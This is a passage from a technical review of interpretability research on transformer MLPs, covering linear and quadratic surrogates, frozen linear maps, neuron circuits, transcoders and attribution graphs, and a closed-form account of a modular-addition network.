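The figure of less than 1% is less impressive than it sounds. If replacing the MLP at every position makes the model 2% worse, replacing it at a random 40% of positions should make it about 0.8% worse. The gates do better than that at some layers, but they are weak predictors. Given one position from each class, they rank the two correctly 54 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It helps that the replacement has little effect at most positions. At layer 12 the median $\delta$ was 0.003, while the top 5% of positions had values above 0.45. Razzhigaev and colleagues saw a similar pattern in some layers of OPT-1.3B, where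 a linear fit had small errors on most tokens and very large ones on a few.

A token's identity did not predict its $\delta$ on new text. Balogh at first thought that it explained high values of $\delta$, because the gate's direction correlated with whether a token was a function word, such as "the" or "of". Balogh listed 221 tokens whose average $\delta$ at layer 12 was high in one set of Wikipedia articles. In a different set, 149 of them occurred often enough to check. Of these, 47 still had a high average and 40 had a negative one, meaning that the linear map did better than the MLP. The correlation between a token's average $\delta$ in the two sets was 0.04, and in fiction it was −0.06.

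Those correlations somewhat overstate the case. They seem to cover only tokens selected for a high cost, some with as few as ten occurrences, and both the selection and the small counts would push a correlation towards zero. Better evidence comes from a regression on 50,000 tokens, in which thirteen properties of each token, including frequency, part of speech and position, together explained at most 1.3% of the variation in $\delta$.

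Balogh concludes that context decides whether a position needs the activation function, but the evidence is weaker. At the last layer, a gate given only the contextual part of $x$ scored 0.605, one given only the token's embedding scored 0.567, and the full gate scored 0.609. At layer 1, the three scores were within 0.005 of one another. A list of words won't predict where the activation function matters, and nothing else tested predicts it well either.

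### Do some layers work better without it?

Balogh's strongest claim is that four MLPs in the middle of GPT-2 Medium were "actively harmful". In the supporting experiment, Balogh replaced the MLPs in layers 10 to 13 with linear maps, froze those maps, and trained the rest of the model for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text. Perplexity on other Wikipedia articles was then 10.2% lower than in the original model.

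GPT-2 had not trained on Wikipedia, however, so further training on it should help with or without the linear maps. Balogh ran this control, and the results change the picture:

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Four linear maps, no further training | +17.9% |
| Four linear maps, after 2,000 steps | −10.2% |
| Four linear maps, after still more training | −13.5% |
| Original model, ordinary fine-tuning | −14.8% |
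| Linear maps and MLPs combined by trained gates | −17.3% |

The versions with frozen linear maps did slightly worse than the original model with ordinary fine-tuning. If the four MLPs had been harmful, removing them should have improved on that control.

Only the gated version beat the control, and it keeps all four MLPs. Its gates blend the outputs of the MLP and the linear path at every position, giving the MLP an average weight of 0.356. The gates are much larger than the $d+1$ version, with about 262,000 parameters in total. The result suggests that a linear path alongside an MLP can be useful, but this design doesn't help with tracing because each of the four layers still has an activation function.

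Whipp ran a similar control on single layers and found a larger gap. Whipp replaced the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 with a linear map and trained only that map for 200 steps, which brought perplexity 6.9 points below the original model's 64.25. Giving the original MLP the same training lowered perplexity by 20.7 points.

The table also shows that replacing several layers at once can raise perplexity more than the single-layer results would suggest. If replacing each of the four layers raised perplexity by 2.5% and these increases compounded, replacing all four would raise it by about 10%, but it rose by 17.9%. The same calculation gives about 34% for twelve layers, but replacing layers 4 to 15 at once raised perplexity by 246%. Balogh measured the single-layer increases on a different split of the text, but that is very unlikely to explain such a gap. A likely reason is that each map was fitted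 to inputs from the intact model, so once earlier layers are approximate too, later maps receive inputs unlike the ones they were fitted to.

Linearising the MLPs one at a time, with 50 training steps after each, reduced the rise in perplexity. With five MLPs replaced, perplexity was back at its starting value, and with twelve replaced it was 72% above that value after a final round of training. Balogh describes linearising the first five layers as "zero cost", but the training itself lowers perplexity on this text, so the result shows only that linearising those layers raised perplexity about as much as training lowered it.

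### When fit and cost disagree

The share of variance that a linear map explains would seem a more direct measure of linearity than perplexity. Whipp measured both for all twelve layers of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and llama-160m, a small model with SwiGLU layers. A selection shows how poorly one predicts the other:

| Layer | Variance explained by linear map | Rise in perplexity (points) |
|---|---|---|
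| GPT-2, layer 0 | 79% | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 95% | 1.1 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 67% | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 0 | 92% | 52 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 1 | 45% | 63 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 96% | 76 |
| llama-160m, layer 3 | 98% | 40 |
| llama-160m, layer 10 | 56% | 8.8 |

Even small errors in the early layers of Pythia and llama hurt the model's performance considerably. The share of total variance explained can also hide a poor fit in many output dimensions. In layer 2 of GPT-2, a linear map explained 99.6% of the total variance but only 16% for the median output dimension, because nearly all of the variance lay along a single direction that happened to be linear. In layer 0 of Pythia, the total was 92% and the median 89%, so that layer is more consistently linear across its output dimensions.

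Neighbouring layers can differ widely. In GPT-2 the share explained fell from 99.6% at layer 2 to 22% at layer 8, then rose to 71% at the last layer. The profiles barely changed when Whipp repeated the measurements on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, so they seem to depend on the models rather than the text.

These models are small, and it is uncertain whether larger ones behave the same way. In two layers of TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, linear maps explained only 4 to 7% of the variance. For the median output dimension, they did worse than a constant prediction, which suggests overfitting. Whipp treats the result as only a rough indication.

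### A quadratic for one neuron

Every interaction between inputs counts as error in a linear surrogate. A quadratic surrogate can represent interactions between pairs of inputs, and researchers can analyse it like a bilinear layer, for instance by finding the eigenvectors of its interaction matrices.

A single ReLU neuron makes a good test, because the answer has an exact formula. Let the neuron's input $z$ be a standard normal variable. The convenient building blocks here are the Hermite polynomials, which begin $1$, $z$ and $z^2 - 1$. They are uncorrelated with one another when $z$ is normal, so each coefficient can be worked out separately. Cutting the series off at any degree gives the best fit of that degree in mean squared error, as *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) notes. The series for ReLU, which appears in *Dataset Distillation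 Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (2026), starts with

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} + \frac{z}{2} + \frac{z^2 - 1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}} + \dots$$

The variance of the neuron's output is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2\pi}$, or about 0.341. The linear term contributes $\frac{1}{4}$ to this, and the quadratic term contributes $\frac{1}{4\pi}$, or about 0.080. The best linear fit therefore explains 73% of the variance, and the best quadratic fit explains 97%.

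| z | ReLU | Best linear fit | Best quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −2.10 | 2.69 |
| −3 | 0 | −1.10 | 0.49 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.90 | 3.49 |

The quadratic is wrong for very negative inputs because a parabola that opens upwards rises on both sides. At $z = -3$ the neuron outputs zero, but the quadratic gives about 0.5, and at $z = -5$ it gives 2.69. Such inputs are so rare under a normal distribution that they hardly affect the 97% figure. But anyone using the quadratic to explain what the network does on an unusual input would attribute a large contribution to a neuron that contributes nothing.

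The 97% also depends on the neuron being on half the time. If its input has mean −2 instead of 0, the neuron is on for only 2.3% of inputs, as a detector for a rare feature might be. Repeating the calculation with the Hermite series for that mean shows that the best linear fit explains about 9% of the variance and the best quadratic fit about 35%.

Some forms of encryption let a server add and multiply encrypted numbers but not apply a function such as GELU, so a model that runs on text encrypted this way has to be a polynomial throughout. Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues (2023), in *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption*, built one by replacing softmax attention with a simpler function, training the model, and then swapping each remaining nonlinear function for a polynomial. Because a polynomial's error grows with the range of inputs it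 has to cover, they added a training stage that penalised large inputs, which narrowed the range entering the activation functions from about 70 to 20.

The finished six-layer model had a perplexity of 19.89, against 18.98 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. With twelve layers, the perplexities were 18.91 and 16.89, and most of the gap came from the final swap. So a transformer can run on polynomials alone with moderately higher perplexity, but these models were trained for the purpose, and their polynomials were not limited to degree 2.

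### From one neuron to a whole layer

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, extend the calculation from one neuron to a layer. They assume the layer's input $x$ is Gaussian with a known mean and covariance. Each neuron's input $u_i$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, so it is also Gaussian.

The best linear surrogate depends on how each neuron's output varies with each entry of $x$. Stein's lemma gives this for any activation function $\sigma$ with an average slope:

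$$\text{Cov}(\sigma(u_i), x_j) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u_i)]\; \text{Cov}(u_i, x_j)$$

(The paper prints $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u_i)x_j]$ on the left, which is the same only if $x_j$ has mean zero.) The activation function affects the covariance only through its average slope. Applying this to every neuron and dividing out the covariance of $x$, we find that the best linear surrogate has the matrix

$$W_{\text{down}}\; \text{diag}\big(\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u)]\big)\; W_{\text{up}}$$

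For ReLU, a neuron's average slope is the probability that the neuron is on. The matrix resembles the earlier one from freezing a ReLU layer's on-off pattern, but it uses the share of inputs on which each neuron is on instead of the ones and zeros for a single input.

This surrogate needs the weights and the mean and covariance of the inputs, but no recorded outputs, so it is closer to weight-based analysis than Balogh's regression is. Belrose and Rigg chose the Gaussian because, of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, it requires the fewest further assumptions. They hope the surrogate will therefore reflect the network and not the peculiarities of a dataset.

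A quadratic surrogate also requires the average of $\sigma(u)\,x_1 x_2$ for every neuron and every pair of inputs. To find it, Belrose and Rigg split each input into a part that $u$ predicts and a remainder that is independent of $u$:

$$x_1 = \alpha_1 + \beta_1 u + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = \alpha_2 + \beta_2 u + \varepsilon_2$$

Multiplying these out and averaging leaves only averages over the single variable $u$:

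$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)x_1x_2] = \beta_1\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)u^2] + (\alpha_1\beta_2 + \alpha_2\beta_1)\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)u] + \big(\alpha_1\alpha_2 + \text{Cov}(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)]$$

The last term differs from the one Belrose and Rigg print, which has the product $\alpha_1\alpha_2\,\text{Cov}(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)$ where the expansion gives a sum. A simple example shows that the sum is right. Let $\sigma$ be the constant 1, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the same variable, with mean 0 and variance 1 and independent of $u$. The average of $x_1x_2$ is then 1. The sum gives $0 + 1 = 1$, while the product gives 0. The last line of the paper's general proof has the correct sum, so the error was made in writing out this special case, but anyone who codes the printed version will get wrong coefficients.

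The same method works for gated layers, whose hidden units multiply $\sigma(u)$ by a second Gaussian variable, and for inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians.

### Tests on handwritten digits

Belrose and Rigg tested their surrogates on a ReLU network with one hidden layer that classifies handwritten digits. They modelled the images as a mixture of ten Gaussians, one for each digit. At the end of training, the quadratic surrogate explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs.

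This figure comes from artificial samples drawn from the mixture, not from real images, although people find it hard to tell such samples from real digits. Solving exactly for the quadratic's coefficients requires a matrix with about 95 billion entries, because the 784 pixels in an image make 307,720 pairs. Belrose and Rigg instead computed the coefficients for standard normal inputs, where this matrix is diagonal, and then adjusted them by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

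They also measured the fit during training. Between about 500 and 4,000 steps, the linear surrogate's fit grew steadily worse while the quadratic surrogate's stayed about the same. They take this to mean that the network first learned mostly linear features and then mostly quadratic ones.

A surrogate can match a network's outputs on samples while relying on different parts of the image. To test whether the linear surrogate relies on the same parts, Belrose and Rigg applied singular value decomposition to it, which gave the ten directions in image space that affect its ten outputs, ranked by their effect. They removed these directions from the test images and ran the original ReLU network on the altered images. Removing four directions brought its accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten brought it close to chance, although a person could still read the digits and 774 of the 784 dimensions were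 untouched.

The network therefore depends on the directions that the linear surrogate identifies. The test provides less evidence about the quadratic part, because the ten directions came from the linear coefficients alone.

### Quadratic surrogates in language models

Belrose and Rigg did not test their method on a language model, and size is an obstacle to doing so. To fit a polynomial of degree $n$ to a layer with $k$ inputs and $d$ neurons, the method builds an array of $dk^n$ numbers. For an MLP in GPT-2 Medium, that means about 4.3 billion numbers at degree 2 and 4.4 trillion at degree 3. They regard degree 2 as the practical limit and acknowledge that their approach is of little use when the best quadratic fits badly. They also acknowledge that real inputs may be too far from Gaussian. In that case, they suggest using the formula as a starting point and training on real samples.

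Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the part of GPT-2 Small's MLP outputs that a linear map misses. On the 10% of tokens where this part was largest, no polynomial explained more than 6% of it at layer 9 or 26% at layer 11. Balogh argues that the neurons act as switches, which smooth curves describe badly.

The experiment reduced each input from 768 dimensions to the 50 with the most variance, which may have discarded directions that matter. It also had little data for fitting the higher degrees, since a full polynomial of degree 4 in 50 variables has 316,251 coefficients and the experiment used 100,000 tokens. A shortage of data doesn't account for the poor fit at degree 2, which needs only 1,326 coefficients and also explained no more than 6% at layer 9 and 26% at layer 11.

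Whipp kept all 768 dimensions but fitted a very small quadratic, equivalent to adding a bilinear layer with 16 hidden units to the best linear map. Across the 36 layers of the three small models, this usually explained less than one percentage point more of the variance than the linear map alone, and at most 13 points more. Whipp infers that what remains is not "low-order multiplicative", but 16 units is a small number compared with the 3,072 neurons in each of these MLPs, and a full quadratic might do much better.

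The small quadratic did improve perplexity in a few early layers. In layer 0 of llama-160m, the linear map alone raised perplexity by 76 points. Adding the 16 units cut that increase to 43 points, although the share of variance explained rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

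## Tracing a trained model with its activation functions left in place

A linear or quadratic surrogate has to work for every input its layer receives. A researcher who wants to explain only one output can instead freeze each neuron's response to one input, which turns every MLP into a linear map that is exact for that input. Another option, which takes more compute, is to train a wide, sparsely active network to imitate the MLP and then trace through the imitation. Both approaches leave the original model unchanged.

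### Freezing a layer for one input

Consider a ReLU layer with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + 3h_2$$

At $x = (3, 1)$, the first neuron receives 4 and is on, and the second receives −1 and is off. With those states fixed, the layer computes $y = x_1 + x_2$, so $x_1$ contributes 3 and $x_2$ contributes 1. If $x_2$ rises above 1.5, the second neuron switches on and the map becomes

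$$y = (x_1 + x_2) + 3(2x_2 - x_1) = -2x_1 + 7x_2$$

The table follows the layer across the threshold, with $x_1$ fixed at 3.

| $x_2$ | Frozen map | From $x_1$ | From $x_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1 + x_2$ | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.4 | $x_1 + x_2$ | 3 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 1.6 | $-2x_1 + 7x_2$ | −6 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | $-2x_1 + 7x_2$ | −6 | 14 | 8 |

The output is continuous at the threshold, but the contribution of $x_1$ in the explanation jumps from 3 to −6 even though $x_1$ stays the same. Each row is exact for its own input, but applying the first row's map to the last row's input would give 5 instead of 8.

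For GELU and Swish, the value to freeze is the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ from Sharkey's modifier vector, which for Swish is $\text{sigmoid}(z)$. Another candidate is the slope of the function at $z$, which is what an ordinary gradient uses. For ReLU the ratio and the slope are the same, but for Swish they can differ considerably:

| $z$ | Swish | Ratio | Slope | Slope × $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.238 | 0.119 | −0.091 | 0.182 |
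| −1 | −0.269 | 0.269 | 0.072 | −0.072 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| 3 | 2.858 | 0.953 | 1.088 | 3.264 |

Multiplying the ratio by $z$ always gives the neuron's output, so contributions that use the ratio add up to that output. The slope predicts the effect of a very small change in $z$, but multiplying it by $z$ can give the wrong sign, as it does at $z = −2$. The ratio is also the function's average slope between 0 and $z$, which makes it a better guide to the effect of setting the whole input to zero.

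### One linear map for a whole transformer

*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) freezes every nonlinear part of a transformer: the attention patterns, the statistics that layer normalisation divides by, and the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ for each neuron. Every layer then becomes a matrix, and the product of these matrices is a single linear map for the model. The map has an entry for every combination of input position, input dimension, output position and output dimension, or about 69 billion entries for 128 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. Atad and colleagues therefore compute only the part that affects one output position, and for most tests they condense it to one score per input token.

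They tested these scores by masking the highest-scoring parts of the input and measuring how far the model's final hidden state moved, which should be a lot if the scores are right. On DeiT-Base, an image classifier, their better version reached above 0.82, compared with less than 0.6 for eight methods that combine attention patterns across layers. On BERT, it reached above 0.158, compared with less than 0.09 for the other methods.

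The advantage largely disappeared on three models that predict the next token. On Phi-1.5, TensorLens scored at most 0.892, while a baseline that averages attention across layers and ignores the MLPs scored 0.934. Atad and colleagues suggest that such models depend mainly on nearby tokens, which would make the masking test less informative. Even so, the test provides little evidence that including the MLPs improves these scores for language models.

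In a second experiment, Atad and colleagues tested whether a frozen map carries over to similar inputs. They averaged the maps from three examples of a relation, such as the one between a profession and its usual workplace, and applied the average to new examples. On most relations, the averaged map matched Pythia-1B's own top prediction more often than an earlier linear method did. On a few, including the typical age for an occupation, both methods were close to guessing.

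They also prove a bound on the error when the input changes from $X$ to $X + \epsilon$. Writing $\mathcal{F}$ for the model and $\mathcal{T}_X$ for the map frozen at $X$,

$$\|\mathcal{T}_X(X+\epsilon) - \mathcal{F}(X+\epsilon)\| \le \|\mathcal{T}_X\|\,\|\epsilon\| + \|\mathcal{F}(X+\epsilon) - \mathcal{F}(X)\|$$

The last term is the entire change in the model's output, so the bound holds even if the frozen map misses all of that change. Any linear map plus a constant satisfies the same inequality if it is correct at $X$, even if its output never changes. The bound therefore adds little to the fact that the frozen map is exact at $X$.

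### Estimating the effect of a patch

Researchers often use activation patching to measure what a component contributes. They run the model on one input, replace the component's activation with its value from another input, and record the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass by multiplying each activation's change by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

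*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps that procedure but computes the multiplier from a frozen model. It holds the same quantities constant as TensorLens does, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs.

The comparison with real patching used 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to name the recipient of a gift. Across eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, estimates made with frozen multipliers matched real patching better than estimates made with gradients, and the gains were larger for MLP outputs and the residual stream than for attention outputs. The largest gain was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with real patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956.

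Part of the improvement probably comes from layer normalisation. Doubling a vector before normalisation barely changes the result, so a gradient assigns the vector as a whole almost no effect. Freezing the denominator removes this problem. RelP changes the treatment of normalisation, attention and activation functions together, so its results don't show how much each change contributes.

Gated layers need one more rule because a SwiGLU unit with its sigmoid frozen still multiplies two linear functions of the input, which makes it bilinear for that input. If the two factors are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient assigns 6 to both, for a total of 12. The half rule divides each contribution by two, so both factors get 3 and the total is correct. The equal split is a convention, since the output comes from the interaction of the two factors and removing either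 would eliminate the whole 6.

### Circuits made of neurons

Many researchers trace circuits through SAE features because they expect circuits made of neurons to be too large. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found support for this in Pythia-70M on a subject-verb agreement task. About 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

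In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that previous comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP's output after the down-projection. The privileged basis hypothesis applies to the hidden units before that projection, not to its output. In Llama 3.1 8B, measuring the hidden units instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

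Their method ranks neurons with a frozen model but tests the resulting circuit on the original:

1. Freeze the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the sigmoid in each neuron, and apply the half rule to gated products.
2. Score each neuron by its contribution to the model's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one, such as "are" over "is" after "The parents".
3. Keep the neurons with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activation, and run the original model on new sentences.

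About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference, and replacing their activations with averages removed nearly all of it. Arora and colleagues run this test with the activation functions working normally, so a circuit chosen from a badly misleading frozen map should fail it. An older method that averages gradients over ten steps between two inputs needed larger circuits and ten backward passes instead of one.

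The circuits are much less compact when they include the connections between neurons. Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons to recover over 80% of the model's preference.

They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The procedure returned 257 neurons. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group did not alter the model's top answer.

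Changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions of this kind. This is evidence that a neuron can have a consistent role across prompts, even though each frozen map used to identify it applies to only one input.

The hand selection weakens the case, since the six groups used in the explanation cover fewer than a tenth of the circuit's neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that there are still too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them. They say that *ADAG* (2026), their automated successor to this method, largely addresses these problems.

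### Transcoders

A transcoder replaces the MLP's neurons with features that researchers hope will be easier to interpret. It has many more hidden units than the MLP, and its training penalises activating more than a few at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) proposed transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to avoid a problem with SAEs. A typical SAE feature combines a very large number of neurons, so tracing it through an MLP requires accounting for each neuron's nonlinearity.

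With transcoders, the step from one feature to another takes a single multiplication. Feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it writes to the residual stream. If its activation is $a_i$, it adds $a_i d_i$ to the stream. A later feature $j$ reads the stream through $e_j$, so along the direct path it receives

$$a_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$$

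For example, if $a_i = 4$ and $e_j \cdot d_i = 0.5$, feature $i$ contributes 2 to feature $j$. Suppose everything else contributes −0.5 and $j$ activates above a threshold of 1. Then $j$ receives 1.5 and is active, and the trace accounts for the 1.5 exactly. The threshold is still an elementwise nonlinearity, though, and without feature $i$, feature $j$ would receive −0.5 and be off.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the design to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features and the reconstructed MLP output are

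$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU outputs its input if the input is above a threshold, and zero otherwise. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

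They then replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with its reconstruction. With the largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. As with Balogh's linear maps, errors accumulate when many layers are replaced at once.

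### Attribution graphs and their error terms

To explain a model's output on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's reconstruction differs from the MLP's true output. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that the error term preserves the original MLP outputs. The local model is therefore built to give the same answer as the original, so their agreement isn't evidence that they compute it in the same way.

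The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ sums over every path from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. All the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. An error term has edges going out but none coming in, so a trace that leads back to one cannot continue.

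In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, one each from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Along each path, features for the word activate features for writing its first letter, which support the answer. "National" has almost no direct effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences where the model attends, which the graph can't show because the attention patterns are frozen.

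Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but the remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues checked graphs by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. They report that the effects generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

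*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora and colleagues based their experiment on its analysis of the question about Dallas. The six groups of neurons in Llama matched the categories that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoders in a different model. In this case, finding the intermediate steps didn't require the extra training.

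Some newer tools also replace attention. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offers a circuit tracer for Qwen3-1.7B that combines transcoders with Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers.

A transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so in principle one could read its circuits without running the model. Ameisen and colleagues used the weights to explain how the 18-layer model adds small numbers, but often found them harder to interpret than graphs for individual prompts. One reason is that superposition can give two unrelated features a sizeable weight between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a model beyond single examples. Their team studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid them.

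### When the stand-in uses a different algorithm

An error term records where a transcoder's output is wrong, but a transcoder can also produce the right output by the wrong method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

When Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this network on random sparse inputs, it recovered almost exactly these two features for each input. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature of the form

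$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

This feature detects $p$ and outputs $p$. The original network has nothing like it, because it treats every input the same way. The feature develops because training rewards sparsity, and the memorised answer uses only one feature for $p$, while the correct method uses three. Olah found that the feature appeared only with both repeated data and a sparsity penalty.

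The other features also have to change, since they would otherwise add to an output that is already correct. In Olah's experiment, the features for the first three inputs rotated so that they no longer activated on $p$. A hand-built version with three inputs, $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$ illustrates the effect. The feature for $x_1$ is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3)$, and the features for $x_2$ and $x_3$ follow the same pattern.

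| Input | Original network | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

The stand-in is correct when only one input is active, and also at the memorised point. It fails when exactly two inputs are active, but if the training data is sparse enough, this happens too rarely to affect the average error much. An attribution graph for $(1, 1, 1)$ would have no error term, and would attribute each output to all three inputs even though each output actually depends on only one.

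The two networks respond differently to small changes in the input. Raising $x_1$ slightly from the input $(1, 1, 1)$ increases only the first output of the original network, but all three outputs of the stand-in. Olah therefore proposes penalising any difference between the networks' Jacobians, the matrices that contain the slope of each output with respect to each input. Comparing full Jacobians would take a lot of computation, but one can instead compare their effects on random vectors. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, although some of the other features remained slightly rotated.

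Olah presents the work as preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence. A perfect match between Jacobians may not be desirable, because neurons in superposition also respond to features other than the one being studied. The toy model shows that a transcoder can learn a false mechanism, but not how often this happens in language models.

Olah also notes that a transcoder can diverge from the model's computation only to a limited extent, because it has to match the model's true state after each layer, using one nonlinearity at a time. Cross-layer transcoders weaken this constraint. Suppose one layer detects A and B together, and the next combines the result with C. If C is already present at the first layer, a single feature there could detect all three and write the answer directly to the next layer. The graph would then show one step where the model takes two. Ameisen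 and colleagues value the cross-layer design partly because it greatly simplifies circuits, but this example suggests some of that simplicity could be misleading.

### A ReLU layer explained by an integral

Researchers can sometimes explain a ReLU layer for all inputs without replacing it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for small transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The main model has one layer, with 512 ReLU neurons and a constant attention pattern.

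Earlier researchers had identified the MLP's inputs and outputs. The model represents a number $a$ by $\cos(ka)$ and $\sin(ka)$ for a few frequencies $k$. Averaging the representations of $a$ and $b$ gives a vector at the angle $\theta = k(a+b)/2$, and the MLP doubles this angle to $k(a+b)$. The researchers had established the doubling by running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs of numbers, but this did not explain how the neurons double the angle.

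Yip and colleagues found a simple pattern in the weights. Nearly every neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has a phase $\phi_i$, so that, up to a scale factor, it computes $\text{ReLU}(\cos(\theta + \phi_i))$. Its effect on the logit of an answer $c$ is proportional to $\cos(kc + 2\phi_i)$, with a phase twice as large. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron as a rectangle:

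$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}(\cos(\theta + \phi))\,\cos(kc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

We can check the formula by substituting $u = \theta + \phi$, which turns the second cosine into $\cos(2u - k(a+b-c))$. This expands into a $\cos 2u$ term and a $\sin 2u$ term. The sine term integrates to zero because $\text{ReLU}(\cos u)$ is symmetric about zero. The ReLU is nonzero only between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, and the integral of $\cos u \cos 2u$ over that range is $\tfrac23$. The result is largest when $c$ equals $a + b$ modulo 59, which is the right answer.

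Even a few neurons give a reasonable approximation. For example, when $\theta$ and $kc$ are both zero, five neurons with phases 72 degrees apart, starting at zero, contribute 1, −0.25, 0, 0 and −0.25. These add up to 0.5, and multiplying by the rectangle width, $2\pi/5$, gives 0.628, compared with the exact value of 0.667.

For a more rigorous check, Yip and colleagues used the integral to bound the error of this approximation for all inputs without running the model on each one. The computation required grows only linearly with the number of parameters. They also report that their interpretation holds in another 150 transformers.

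This was possible because the features on both sides of the MLP were already known, and neurons with the same frequency differed mainly in phase and scale, so one formula could describe them all. ReLU also helped. Since $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$, the differences in scale could be factored out of the activation function, which GELU or Swish would not allow exactly. Researchers haven't found comparable regularity across the MLPs of large language models.

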